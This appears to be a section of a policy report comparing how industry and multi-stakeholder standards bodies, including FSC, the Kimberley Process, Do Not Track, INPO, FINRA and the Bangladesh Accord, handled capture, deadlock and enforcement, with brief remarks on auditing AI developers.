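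Back-checks could also work for AI developers. A second team could rerun a safety test, check for records that the developer ran the tests it reported, or try to access model files that the developer says it has locked down. These checks would catch the equivalent of the crudest failure in Gujarat, reported readings that nobody took. The team would need guaranteed access to the developer's systems.

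Rewarding AI auditors for accuracy would be difficult because two teams may disagree with no clear way to decide who was right. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant and both teams measured the same chimney or outlet with the same equipment, so the auditor's bonus depended on the difference between two readings. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and two competent teams can reach different answers without either being careless or dishonest. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its conclusion. Standard-writers could avoid this by requiring only what a second team can reproduce, such as a specified test with a published pass mark, but companies could then meet the standard while neglecting risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

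## Case histories of capture and deadlock

Auditors can only check firms against rules that a body has adopted. Most evidence on how capture and deadlock affect those rules comes from histories of particular disputes. Four of these left a long public record. Two concern certification schemes, for forests and for diamonds, and two concern negotiations over online tracking and facial recognition. At least one participant walked out in each case. The histories are useful here for judging whether firms weakened a rule, blocked it, or honestly disagreed with its supporters.

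### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

FSC soon had competitors. The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and required all its members to comply with it. Canadian paper producers supported a national programme. PEFC began as a pan-European scheme, dropped Europe from its name in 2003 and became an umbrella for national schemes from Chile to Malaysia, including the two North American ones. Many of these schemes originally required companies only to measure and review their own objectives, whereas FSC set requirements for the forest itself. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coming to a store near you* repeats environmentalists' favourite example of the difference, that Pacific Lumber formally complied with SFI during the same period in which California suspended its forestry licence after hundreds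 of violations.

Cashore, Auld and Newsom's *Governing through markets* (2004) followed the contest in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Their separate account of the American contest, *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (2003), found that competing for acceptance changed the programmes. According to Lawson and Cashore's *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, FSC made some of its principles more palatable to industry, while SFI turned flexible guidance into more systematic rules and shared some of its authority over them.

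Competition between labels gives forest companies an influence over FSC that its voting rules do not. Other FSC members know that a costly rule may lead a landowner to take the SFI label instead, so the landowner can influence the rules without winning a vote in FSC's assembly. Cashore and colleagues saw FSC having trouble keeping its core members satisfied as it adapted to become more than a niche label.

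If this pressure had captured the text, FSC's American standard should have drifted towards SFI's. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the two on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. Neither programme changed much in the range of issues it covered. Both added mandatory requirements, but FSC added more, so the gap between them widened. FSC's additions were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Some of the differences were large:

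| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights |
| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, apart from limited areas with clear conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped as conservation forest | Support for conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore it |
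| Workers' right to organise | Freedom to associate, and a procedure for disputes | Obey the law and provide training on workers' rights |

The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* nevertheless called the two programmes "very similar in many regards". They cover much the same topics, but differ in what compliance would cost a forest manager.

This is fairly good evidence against a race to the bottom in the wording of the American standard. But the comparison leaves out auditing, where FSC's growth may have done more damage. In 2008, three managers at ASI, FSC's accreditor, oversaw 8,000 certificates. By 2011 there were more than 22,000 certificates and still only three managers. Understaffing on this scale suggests weak compliance, but it would be evidence of capture only if companies had kept the staff small on purpose.

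### One company in two regions

FSC's regional groups write detailed rules for the forests in their regions, and in the late 1990s JD Irving took part in two of these groups with opposite results. The family-owned firm, based in New Brunswick, managed over two million hectares on both sides of the Canada-US border. It supported FSC earlier than most large North American firms. Lawson and Cashore think it wanted to answer critics of its pesticide spraying and clear-cutting and to stand out from competitors that were choosing SFI.

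In the US Northeast, the working group agreed on formal procedures at its first meeting in August 1997, before it discussed anything controversial. As members came to trust one another, they settled most matters by consensus and seldom needed the voting rules. The group had a draft by May 1998, and Irving stayed in the process.

In Canada's Maritime provinces, the drafting committee relied on consensus from the start and had few rules for what to do if members could not agree. It met for two or three days a month over more than two years and made progress partly by putting off the hardest questions, above all the use of chemical pesticides and herbicides. On 11 November 1998, a new steering committee agreed to ban these chemicals, with case-by-case exceptions. Irving's leadership reportedly withdrew its consent the next day, and the other members sought ratification anyway.

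A Canadian panel rejected Irving's appeal but recommended changes to the procedure. FSC's international office eventually wrote its own wording, which required certified firms to phase out the chemicals but set no deadline. It conditionally endorsed the standard on 20 December 1999. Nine days later, Irving gave up its certificate in the region and called the regional body unrepresentative and biased.

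Irving's supporters believed that extremists had hijacked the process, and some details support this view. An association of medium-sized forest companies put forward nominees for the steering committee, but two dropped out of the selection, one reportedly because nobody contacted him. The committee then revised the whole draft in three days at its first meeting, without Irving's lead executive on certification. Campaigners saw Irving as a powerful company unused to losing, and its retreat from a compromise after one day supports their view. Irving lost the argument and left without weakening or blocking the rule, and FSC ended up with a stricter text that applied to no large industrial forest.

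The contrast with the Northeast makes a good case for agreeing on voting rules early, but Lawson and Cashore think older politics mattered more. Environmental groups in the Northeast had already spent years negotiating with companies in public forums. Those in the Maritimes felt that provincial governments had shut them out for decades, and they treated FSC as a counterweight to them. The clear rules in the Northeast may therefore have resulted partly from good relations.

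### Greenpeace's departure and FSC's position since

Campaigners have left FSC as well. The forest campaign group Fern withdrew in 2011. In March 2018, Greenpeace International (2018), a founding member, announced that it would not renew its membership. It no longer trusted FSC alone to guarantee enough protection and complained that FSC applied its rules inconsistently, especially where governance was weak, according to Pulp & Paper Canada's *Greenpeace ends FSC membership*. It also wanted certification schemes to publish auditors' assessments and maps of certified areas so that outsiders could check them. Greenpeace still told companies that needed new wood to buy fully FSC-certified wood, but to make further checks of their own, TTJ reported.

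FSC largely accepted the accusation that it had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". In ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018), it said that forestry and harvesting were part of its core mandate, and that it also safeguarded against illegal logging and deforestation. FSC's director general, Kim Carstensen, pointed to research on certified concessions in the Congo Basin, according to CIFOR's *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*. The later camera study of large mammals in that region also counts against the claim that FSC fails where governance is weak, though it could not show that certification was the cause.

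Greenpeace's offices in Canada, the United States and New Zealand remained FSC members. Greenpeace Canada said it stayed because certification rewarded responsible companies in Canada and because FSC was a place to negotiate over caribou habitat and Indigenous rights.

The environmental chamber keeps its third of FSC's votes however many members leave. But when the strictest members resign in protest at industry influence, they can slightly increase that influence, because the remaining members are more moderate on average and companies can win a majority in the chamber more easily.

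Scholars who apply Antonio Gramsci's Marxist theory of how dominant groups keep others' consent disagree about the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). One critique accepts that FSC brought different sectors together to write new standards, but argues that market forces and the gap in resources between companies and campaigners kept it from transforming commercial forestry or stopping tropical deforestation. Campaigners then have to either endorse a weak scheme or damage its legitimacy by leaving. *Is Forest Certification a Hegemonic Force?* uses the same theory but reaches a more favorable conclusion after a close comparison of FSC with the labels that producers created. The two readings are compatible, because the first judges FSC against what forests needed and the second against the labels that would have replaced it.

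Earthsight makes the accusation of capture most directly in an open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, which says that industry voices increasingly drown out environmental members, usually weakening standards. The American comparison does not support that as a general claim. The accusation is more plausible for tracking wood volumes to catch false labels, where members had got no further than a "roadmap" by 2025. FSC disputes that false labelling is widespread. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that FSC blocked four certificate holders after checks on birch plywood, and that after an investigation in Kazakhstan two companies left and one was barred from recertification. Those cases show that FSC acts on the false claims it finds, but not how many it misses, which tracking would reveal.

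The 2025 vote on large untouched forests looks less like capture. FSC had restricted logging there, and Utrecht University calls the new approach a policy shift. Joeri Zwerts, who led the camera study, sponsored the motion, and it passed by an overwhelming majority. Every motion needs a majority in the environmental chamber, so companies could not have imposed this one.

Another motion that year shows how hard it can be to tell obstruction from caution. It would have added requirements to FSC's remedy process, through which companies make amends for past harm to forests and communities. *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, objected that the extra steps would delay justice for the people harmed. Supporters of such requirements can reply that a company should not recover its good name too easily. Both sides could be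 sincere, yet each could accuse the other of serving the companies.

According to FSC, members also tabled a motion on the criteria for assigning new members to chambers. Companies would have to get past these criteria to gain votes outside their own chamber.

### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process has certified rough diamonds since 2003 to keep those that fund wars out of the legal trade. Member states pass laws and control imports and exports, while the diamond industry and campaign groups attend as observers. It is only a partial example of a multi-stakeholder initiative because states, rather than companies, undertake to meet the standard. The states decide by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.

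The Kimberley Process standard depends on the definition of a conflict diamond, which mainly covers diamonds that finance rebel movements against legitimate governments. Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields, killing hundreds of people and driving thousands of local miners off their claims, according to *Global Witness leaves ‘diamond laundering’ Kimberley Process, calls Zimbabwe decision an outrage*. Because the army acted for a recognised government, diamonds from Marange could fall outside the definition.

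Global Witness, the campaign group that first exposed the trade in blood diamonds and helped to found the Kimberley Process, walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa with other NGOs in June 2011 (Global Witness, 2011). Later that year, the Process allowed Zimbabwe to export diamonds from Marange, and in December Global Witness left for good. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (2011), the group said the scheme had failed three tests: Zimbabwe, the trade in conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, and Venezuela's blatant breaches of the rules.

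The industry's World Diamond Council replied that nobody could contribute to the Kimberley Process from outside it, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* also defended the scheme. It accepted almost all of the criticism but denied that the Process was outdated, arguing that it was ineffective but had "teeth" and could be made to work.

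In 2013, a coalition of rebel groups called Seleka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, and the Kimberley Process stopped the country's diamond exports. It did not fully lift the embargo until 2024, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. The Process could act when the violence came from rebels and its definition of conflict diamonds clearly applied. This suggests that the definition caused much of the failure at Marange, although complaints about Venezuela show that members also tolerated breaches of rules they had agreed to.

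The Kimberley Process still has not changed its definition of conflict diamonds. A meeting in May 2025 made progress, but in November delegates in Dubai failed to agree on a change for the third year running. According to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU wanted the definition to cover violence by state forces, and African producers did not. The Dubai meeting also did not choose a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025).

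The Kimberley Process is a poor example of capture by firms, because the companies supported reform. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reports that the World Diamond Council expressed "profound regret" and blamed a small number of participants. If there was capture, it was by the producing governments, which vote on a rule that would apply to their own armies while their critics only observe. But Western states share the blame. Under consensus, their refusal to accept a definition without state forces also prevents agreement, and it may have prevented a smaller improvement that both sides could have accepted. African governments may also sincerely fear that richer countries would use a broad definition selectively against them.

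Even without such a split, consensus among so many members is easily blocked. The Process had 86 member countries in 2025, or 60 members if the EU's 27 count as one. If each of the 60 had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only about 30 per cent of the time.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Mueller and Yoo cite as a standards body that moved faster than its rival, spent more than seven years on Do Not Track, a privacy signal that hardly anyone obeyed. A browser with the feature switched on adds a short line to each request, telling websites that the user does not want to be tracked. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011, and Google did so in late 2012. In September 2011, W3C formed a working group to define the signal and decide how websites should respond to it.

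The signal itself was comparatively easy, and the group had largely finished designing it by 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). A separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), covered what sites should do. Its editors at various times included staff of Google and of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The document describes practices to which a website "may claim adherence", so a site could also ignore them.

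In 2013, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents online advertisers, left the talks in W3C's Do Not Track group, and co-chair Peter Swire left in the same month. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised "renewed momentum", but that Swire was among those who doubted the group would succeed. W3C polled the members on whether to stop. Those who wanted to continue included Microsoft and two of the three co-chairs, one from Intel and one from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

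W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group kept going on fewer and fewer resources. Its last charter, *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), gave it a tenth of one staff member's time from January 2017. The group hoped that its Do Not Track signal could help websites obtain the consent that the GDPR, the EU's new privacy law, required. W3C closed the group in January 2019. According to W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, too few sites and browsers had deployed the system to justify going further, and there was no sign that more would. Apple removed Do Not Track from its browser the next month. By then the feature could even harm privacy, because websites can identify people by unusual combinations of browser settings, and Do Not Track added one more setting to the combination.

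Once this standard was voluntary, advertisers could defeat it by doing nothing, without diluting the text or outvoting its supporters. Anyone checking for the usual signs of capture, such as companies filling the seats or weakening successive drafts, would miss this kind of failure, and it would be counted as a success in a tally of finished documents.

University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) warns against putting all the blame on advertisers. News sites and other publishers depend on advertising, and a ban on tracking would have devastated many of them. That is a legitimate reason to oppose a ban, but the Do Not Track standard left the choice to each user. It also allowed users to set a preference for a single site, so a newspaper could have asked its readers for an exception. Dependence on advertising explains why publishers wanted generous exceptions better than why so few websites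 responded to the signal at all. Self-interest is the simpler explanation, since no law or penalty backed the standard.

### The facial recognition talks

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, began a similar effort in December 2013. It invited companies, trade associations and privacy groups to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Joining would be voluntary, but the code would be enforceable once a company adopted it, according to Mintz's *Recognizable Faces Disappear From Facial Recognition Meetings* (2015). That design dealt with one weakness of Do Not Track but also gave companies more reason to fight over the wording.

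The talks on facial recognition broke down over consent. The privacy groups held that in many situations a company should identify a face only if the person has agreed beforehand. They wrote that industry representatives could not agree on any concrete scenario in which that should be the rule (domain-b, *Nine privacy groups to withdraw from talks over facial recognition*, 2015). Nine groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), left on 16 June 2015, after 16 months of meetings. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America thought the process was "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their present or future business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015).

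*Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) reports that an industry group replied that everyone wanted the same outcome. The group predicted agreement on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over sharing their data "with anyone who otherwise would not have access". This was a real offer, but it concerned what happens after a company has collected someone's facial data, and the privacy groups were asking for a say before that point. Such disagreement need not involve bad faith, since a shop that wants to recognise known thieves, for example, cannot sensibly ask their permission first.

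Alvaro Bedoya, who directed a privacy centre at Georgetown University, said that most leading companies already switched on facial recognition only for customers who chose it, because of state laws and good business sense. The trade associations at the talks were defending a position less protective than their own members' practice, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. A trade association also has to keep its least careful members, and it may want to preserve options that no member uses yet. If Bedoya was right, infeasibility cannot explain why the associations refused to accept any case in which prior consent would be required, because large companies were already obtaining it.

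The talks continued without the nine groups and produced recommendations in June 2016. Privacy and consumer advocates said these were not worthy of the name "best practices" (U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016)). Of the four histories, this one has the strongest signs of capture by firms, because industry finished the text largely by itself and its negotiating position left out a requirement that several large companies already met. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture still requires proof of intent, and minutes of what the associations told their members would be better evidence of that than the critics' account of the talks.

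### What leaving and slowness can protect

Campaigners give a standards body credibility, and they can withdraw it by leaving. When the nine groups left, Bedoya argued that nobody could call what remained a multi-stakeholder process. If they had stayed and lost, the recommendations would have carried their names, and legislators might have mistaken the result for a compromise. Ian Smillie, who co-founded Partnership Africa Canada, another group in the diamond campaign, told the Enough Project that Global Witness could have more impact outside the Kimberley Process than inside it.

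He may have been right about public warnings, but there is little sign in these histories that leaving reforms the body itself. The Kimberley Process has the same definition 14 years after Global Witness left. The facial recognition text went ahead, with no one left in the talks to oppose its weaker parts. FSC continues without Greenpeace International, and its later changes cannot be confidently traced to that departure. The threat of leaving may be more useful than leaving, because companies lose something if campaigners leave, but campaigners also lose their votes. Successful threats may also never become public.

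Vetoes slow decisions, but they also protect standards from being weakened. The diamond embargo on the Central African Republic lasted 11 years partly because lifting it also required consensus. FSC's voting rule frustrates campaigners when they want wood tracking, but it also stopped companies from rewriting the American standard to match SFI's while that label was competing for their business. Campaigners who want majority rule might have lost votes under it in the years when they were weakest.

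Delay works as a defence only if the existing rule is worth protecting. Forestry had a demanding standard to preserve, but facial recognition had none, so delay did the companies no harm and left people without protection. Delay also protects less as conditions change. The definition of conflict diamonds was written for the rebel wars of the 1990s, and it has gradually come to fit the violence around diamond mines less well, although nobody voted to weaken it.

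### How fame distorts the sample

Case histories can be heavily biased towards scandals. Suppose that 20 of 100 bodies fail, and that researchers and journalists write about 15 of the failures but only 4 of the successes. Then 15 of the 19 histories would describe failures, although 80 of the 100 bodies worked. The four cases here are deliberately a biased selection, because each became well known through a dispute or a resignation. They show how capture and deadlock can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

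The record of each dispute is also one-sided. Campaigners who leave publish their reasons, while those who stay rarely explain themselves at such length, and companies have little motive to describe how they lobbied. A historian therefore has a detailed account from one side and press quotations from the other, and may mistake the better-documented case for the stronger one.

Case histories also can't show what would have happened without the body. Critics fault FSC for failing to stop tropical deforestation, but governments had already failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992, and it isn't clear that a stronger law would have appeared without FSC. It might have, if the label made legislators less worried about forests. Similarly, the facial recognition talks may have distracted Congress from writing a privacy law, or Congress may have done nothing anyway.

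The sample leaves out bodies that attracted little outside attention. The organisers of FSC's group in the US Northeast deliberately kept its talks quiet and business-like, and outsiders might never have examined them if Irving had not quit the neighbouring process. A fairer sample would take ten bodies at random from a complete list, such as the 45 in the 2017 survey, so that bodies whose meetings nobody has ever complained about could be included.

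## Case histories of self-regulators that could punish their members

Websites could ignore Do Not Track without penalty, and JD Irving could give up its FSC certificate. Other bodies have attached far more serious consequences to breaking the rules or leaving. American nuclear plants admit inspectors from an institute that their owners founded in 1979. A private regulator can put American stockbrokers out of business. Clothing brands signed a binding contract with trade unions after a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013.

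The cases in this section are the strongest counter-examples to the record so far, but most of them are not multi-stakeholder initiatives. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) are industry bodies, although FINRA has people from outside the industry on its board and a federal agency supervising it. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a multi-stakeholder body, governed jointly by unions and companies. Its rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, was a company body with union advisers. People often cite these bodies as successes, so this selection is biased towards success, unlike a list of scandals.

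### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the country's nuclear utilities set up INPO and agreed to pay for it, although no law required them to. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* credits self-regulation with much of the transformation in nuclear safety that followed. The title refers to the reactor owners, who shared a reputation and depended on each other financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute when an accident costs more than the responsible owner's insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the federal regulator, thinks the utilities grasped this only after Three Mile Island and then acted at once.

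INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant. Around the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Between visits it collects data on equipment failures, power output and unusual events, which managers can use to compare a plant's reactors with each other or with the rest of the industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap in performance, it writes up an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). It also scores each plant from 1 (the best) to 5, but does not publish the scores.

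Chief executives of nuclear utilities learn how one another's plants are doing. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they met several times a year and had to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. A confidential report would do little to shame a company publicly, but the other executives can understand it and have a financial reason to care.

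Insurance makes it hard to leave INPO. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums. Membership is therefore close to compulsory in practice, although the law doesn't require it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes 27 members that have belonged continuously, and an industry that gave INPO "ample authority" to press them for change.

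INPO cannot close a reactor, but the NRC can, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown INPO condemned the company's management, and senior executives left the following year. INPO's pressure helped to change the leadership, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

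The industry's performance improved. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by 2002. Output measures safety only indirectly, although a plant that keeps breaking down is usually also less safe. In 2010 INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, and its former head, Zack Pate, neither of them a neutral witness, told the commission investigating the oil spill that self-regulation had transformed safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

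Several other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience with young plants, and electricity deregulation in the 1990s gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar non-members to compare them with, and because its scores are confidential, outsiders can't test whether plants improved after a bad review. Inspectors from both bodies also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

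INPO probably improved safety, given how much effort its members put into it, but the evidence cannot separate its effect from the regulator's. The oil spill commission recommended self-policing for drilling companies only as a supplement to government oversight.

### Stockbrokers

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). A firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, so resigning means giving up that business. FINRA's penalties can therefore be heavier than those of a voluntary body. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm and order it to repay customers. It can also bar individuals from the industry, so a salesperson cannot escape a penalty by moving to another firm. Member firms pay most of its costs through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines its budget, governance and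 regulatory work.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), could also punish its members but failed to police its own market. NASD began work in 1939, a year after Congress passed a law providing for such associations. By the 1990s it also owned Nasdaq, then the second-largest American stock market. Nasdaq relied on market makers, firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. The difference, called the spread, is income for the firm and a cost for investors.

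Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. By an unwritten convention, market makers quoted many stocks only in quarters, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125. The SEC found that market makers followed the convention in more than 90 per cent of Nasdaq's larger domestic stocks priced above $10, and that traders sometimes harassed or refused to deal with firms that broke it.

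NASD knew about the practice for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention, which one member called an "ethic", and decided to leave the matter to a trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive sent management a memo describing the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads, but management did not investigate. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study suggesting that the dealers were tacitly colluding. NASD responded with public denials and research intended to discredit the two economists. Its contract with another economist allowed it to suppress his findings for $1,000.

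Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that ran NASD. NASD's district committees decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged them, and ruled on applications to join. In New York, a committee closely scrutinised applicants likely to make heavy use of an automatic system for small orders that market makers disliked. NASD also pursued existing users of that system vigorously while treating market makers gently. When a market maker refused to trade at its own quoted price, NASD acted only on a written complaint and usually imposed a small penalty. It brought two such cases against its larger members in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993, two in 1994, and 13 in 1995, when the SEC was investigating.

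The NASD case comes closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than any of the disputes over forests, diamonds or online privacy. The law defined the public interest, the influence lasted for years, and committee records show that members knew about the convention. Intent is less certain. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers, and NASD settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It was probably weak capture, because NASD still enforced many rules that protected investors.

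The SEC (1996) censured NASD in a settlement announced that August. NASD had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq. Under the settlement, it agreed to stop letting industry committees decide whom to prosecute, to have professional hearing officers preside over cases, and to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years.

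Federal supervision therefore worked, but it took six years to get from the committee's discussion to the censure. The SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It opened its formal inquiry only after the economists' study, investor lawsuits and newspaper reports. A government study had described some of the same abuses in 1963, including dealers who refused to honour their quotes.

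FINRA now routinely imposes sanctions, mostly on individuals. The 2024 figures come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and the 2025 figures from its annual report.

| Sanction | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals barred | 182 | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 4 | 4 |
| Repayments to customers ordered | $24.0 million | $17.1 million |

FINRA also imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. That year its board returned $150 million in fees to member firms, in line with its policy of breaking even over time. FINRA barred or suspended fewer than one in a thousand of the people it oversees. That could mean the threat of punishment deters misconduct, or that FINRA misses or tolerates much of it.

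FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 a year earlier, according to a law firm's count in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Without a single $26 million penalty against the broker Robinhood, total fines would have fallen too. Critics say that FINRA concentrates on firms that cannot afford to fight back. FINRA brought 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024, according to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. The same article cites a study which found that about 30 per cent of sanctioned brokers were still active in the industry within two years, and that firms hiring them had a 25 per cent higher rate of later misconduct than other firms.

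Some of the pressure on FINRA comes from people who want less enforcement. In June 2026 two outside experts, reviewing FINRA's enforcement work at its request, made 24 recommendations. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* reports that many addressed members' complaints, and that one would let firms challenge FINRA's demands for information before a neutral decision-maker. A bill in Congress would transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. Its sponsor, Lisa McClain, objects to forcing investors into an "industry-run private justice system". But in The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, the head of a financial technology company said that advisers and brokers would prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. The SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025, so the transfer could reduce supervision even if it removed a conflict of interest.

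In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. This protects firms from being closed unfairly by a private body, but it also delays FINRA's strongest penalty.

The board reform of the 1990s may not last either. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority again. The source is a small blog, so the report needs to be checked against the filing. If the report is accurate, the proposal would undo one of the main remedies for NASD's capture, though it would not by itself restore the old system, in which traders also decided which traders to prosecute.

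### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but managers sent the garment workers back in. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017), a comparison of the Accord and the Alliance, reports that auditors had recently inspected two of the factories in the building for compliance with a voluntary code.

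The Accord followed in May. Two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed it with the brands, which eventually numbered more than 200, and four campaign groups signed as witnesses. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, chaired its steering committee, on which factory owners had no seat. The brands promised to help pay for the programme and to keep buying from Bangladesh for two years, so that factory owners would have the orders to justify repairs. If a brand broke its commitments, unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of its home country.

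Walmart, Gap and other mostly American companies objected to the Accord's legal obligations and formed the Alliance in July 2013. It eventually had 29 members. Its board had four brand representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until he resigned in 2015, the president of the Bangladeshi employers' association. Unions had only an advisory committee. The Alliance could legally enforce payment of members' fees, but not a promise to keep buying from Bangladesh.

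| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 1,454 | 662 |
| Factories sent to a government panel as possible threats to life | 34 | 26 |
| Factories closed after the panel's review (four counted in both columns) | 16 | 8 |
| Factories cut off or suspended as suppliers by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Factories with a registered union at the time of the disaster | 65 of about 1,500 | 21 of 598 |

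Both bodies published their inspection reports, whereas ordinary buyers' audits remain private. Engineers checked structures, wiring and fire safety against shared standards, and each body accepted the other's inspections of factories that supplied both. Each later reported that factories had completed roughly nine tenths of the required repairs by the end of 2018, but these self-reported figures are too similar to show that one design worked better.

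The Alliance suspended about 15 factories for every 100 it inspected, compared with about 3 for the Accord. If union seats make a body stricter, the Accord should have had the higher rate. But a suspended factory may lay off workers, so a higher rate is not clearly better for them. The Accord had also committed its brands to help factories finance repairs, which gave the brands a reason to keep working with factories that were slow to make them.

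Workers made 98,580 calls to the Alliance's free helpline between July 2014 and October 2016, about a fifth of them on safety, including reports of fires, locked exits and cracked walls. The Accord received only 67 complaints in a similar period, but it could investigate them and issue rulings that factories had to obey to keep supplying its brands. After the Dress and Dismatic factory forced out nine workers who had raised safety concerns, the Accord ordered it to reinstate them with back pay, and the managers complied.

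In another case, BEO Apparel, which supplied the German discounter Lidl and employed about 1,000 people, dismissed 48 workers who had attended a meeting arranged by the Accord. It refused an order to take them back. Accord negotiators then watched people beat a union leader and other employees with sticks and iron bars, and had to call the police before they could leave. The owner soon closed the factory, and everyone there lost their job, though the dismissed workers received their back pay.

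Workers were paid faster under the Alliance than under the Accord. When a dangerous factory closed, the Alliance paid workers up to two months' wages from its fund, often starting within days, and expected the employer to pay two more. The Accord entitled workers to at least four months' pay, but it expected employers to provide the money and unions to negotiate for it. Of the eight factories that closed permanently, workers had received the full amount at one and two or three months' pay at three. The other four cases were still unsettled when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote. Some trade unionists whose organisations had signed the Accord were more satisfied with how fast the Alliance paid.

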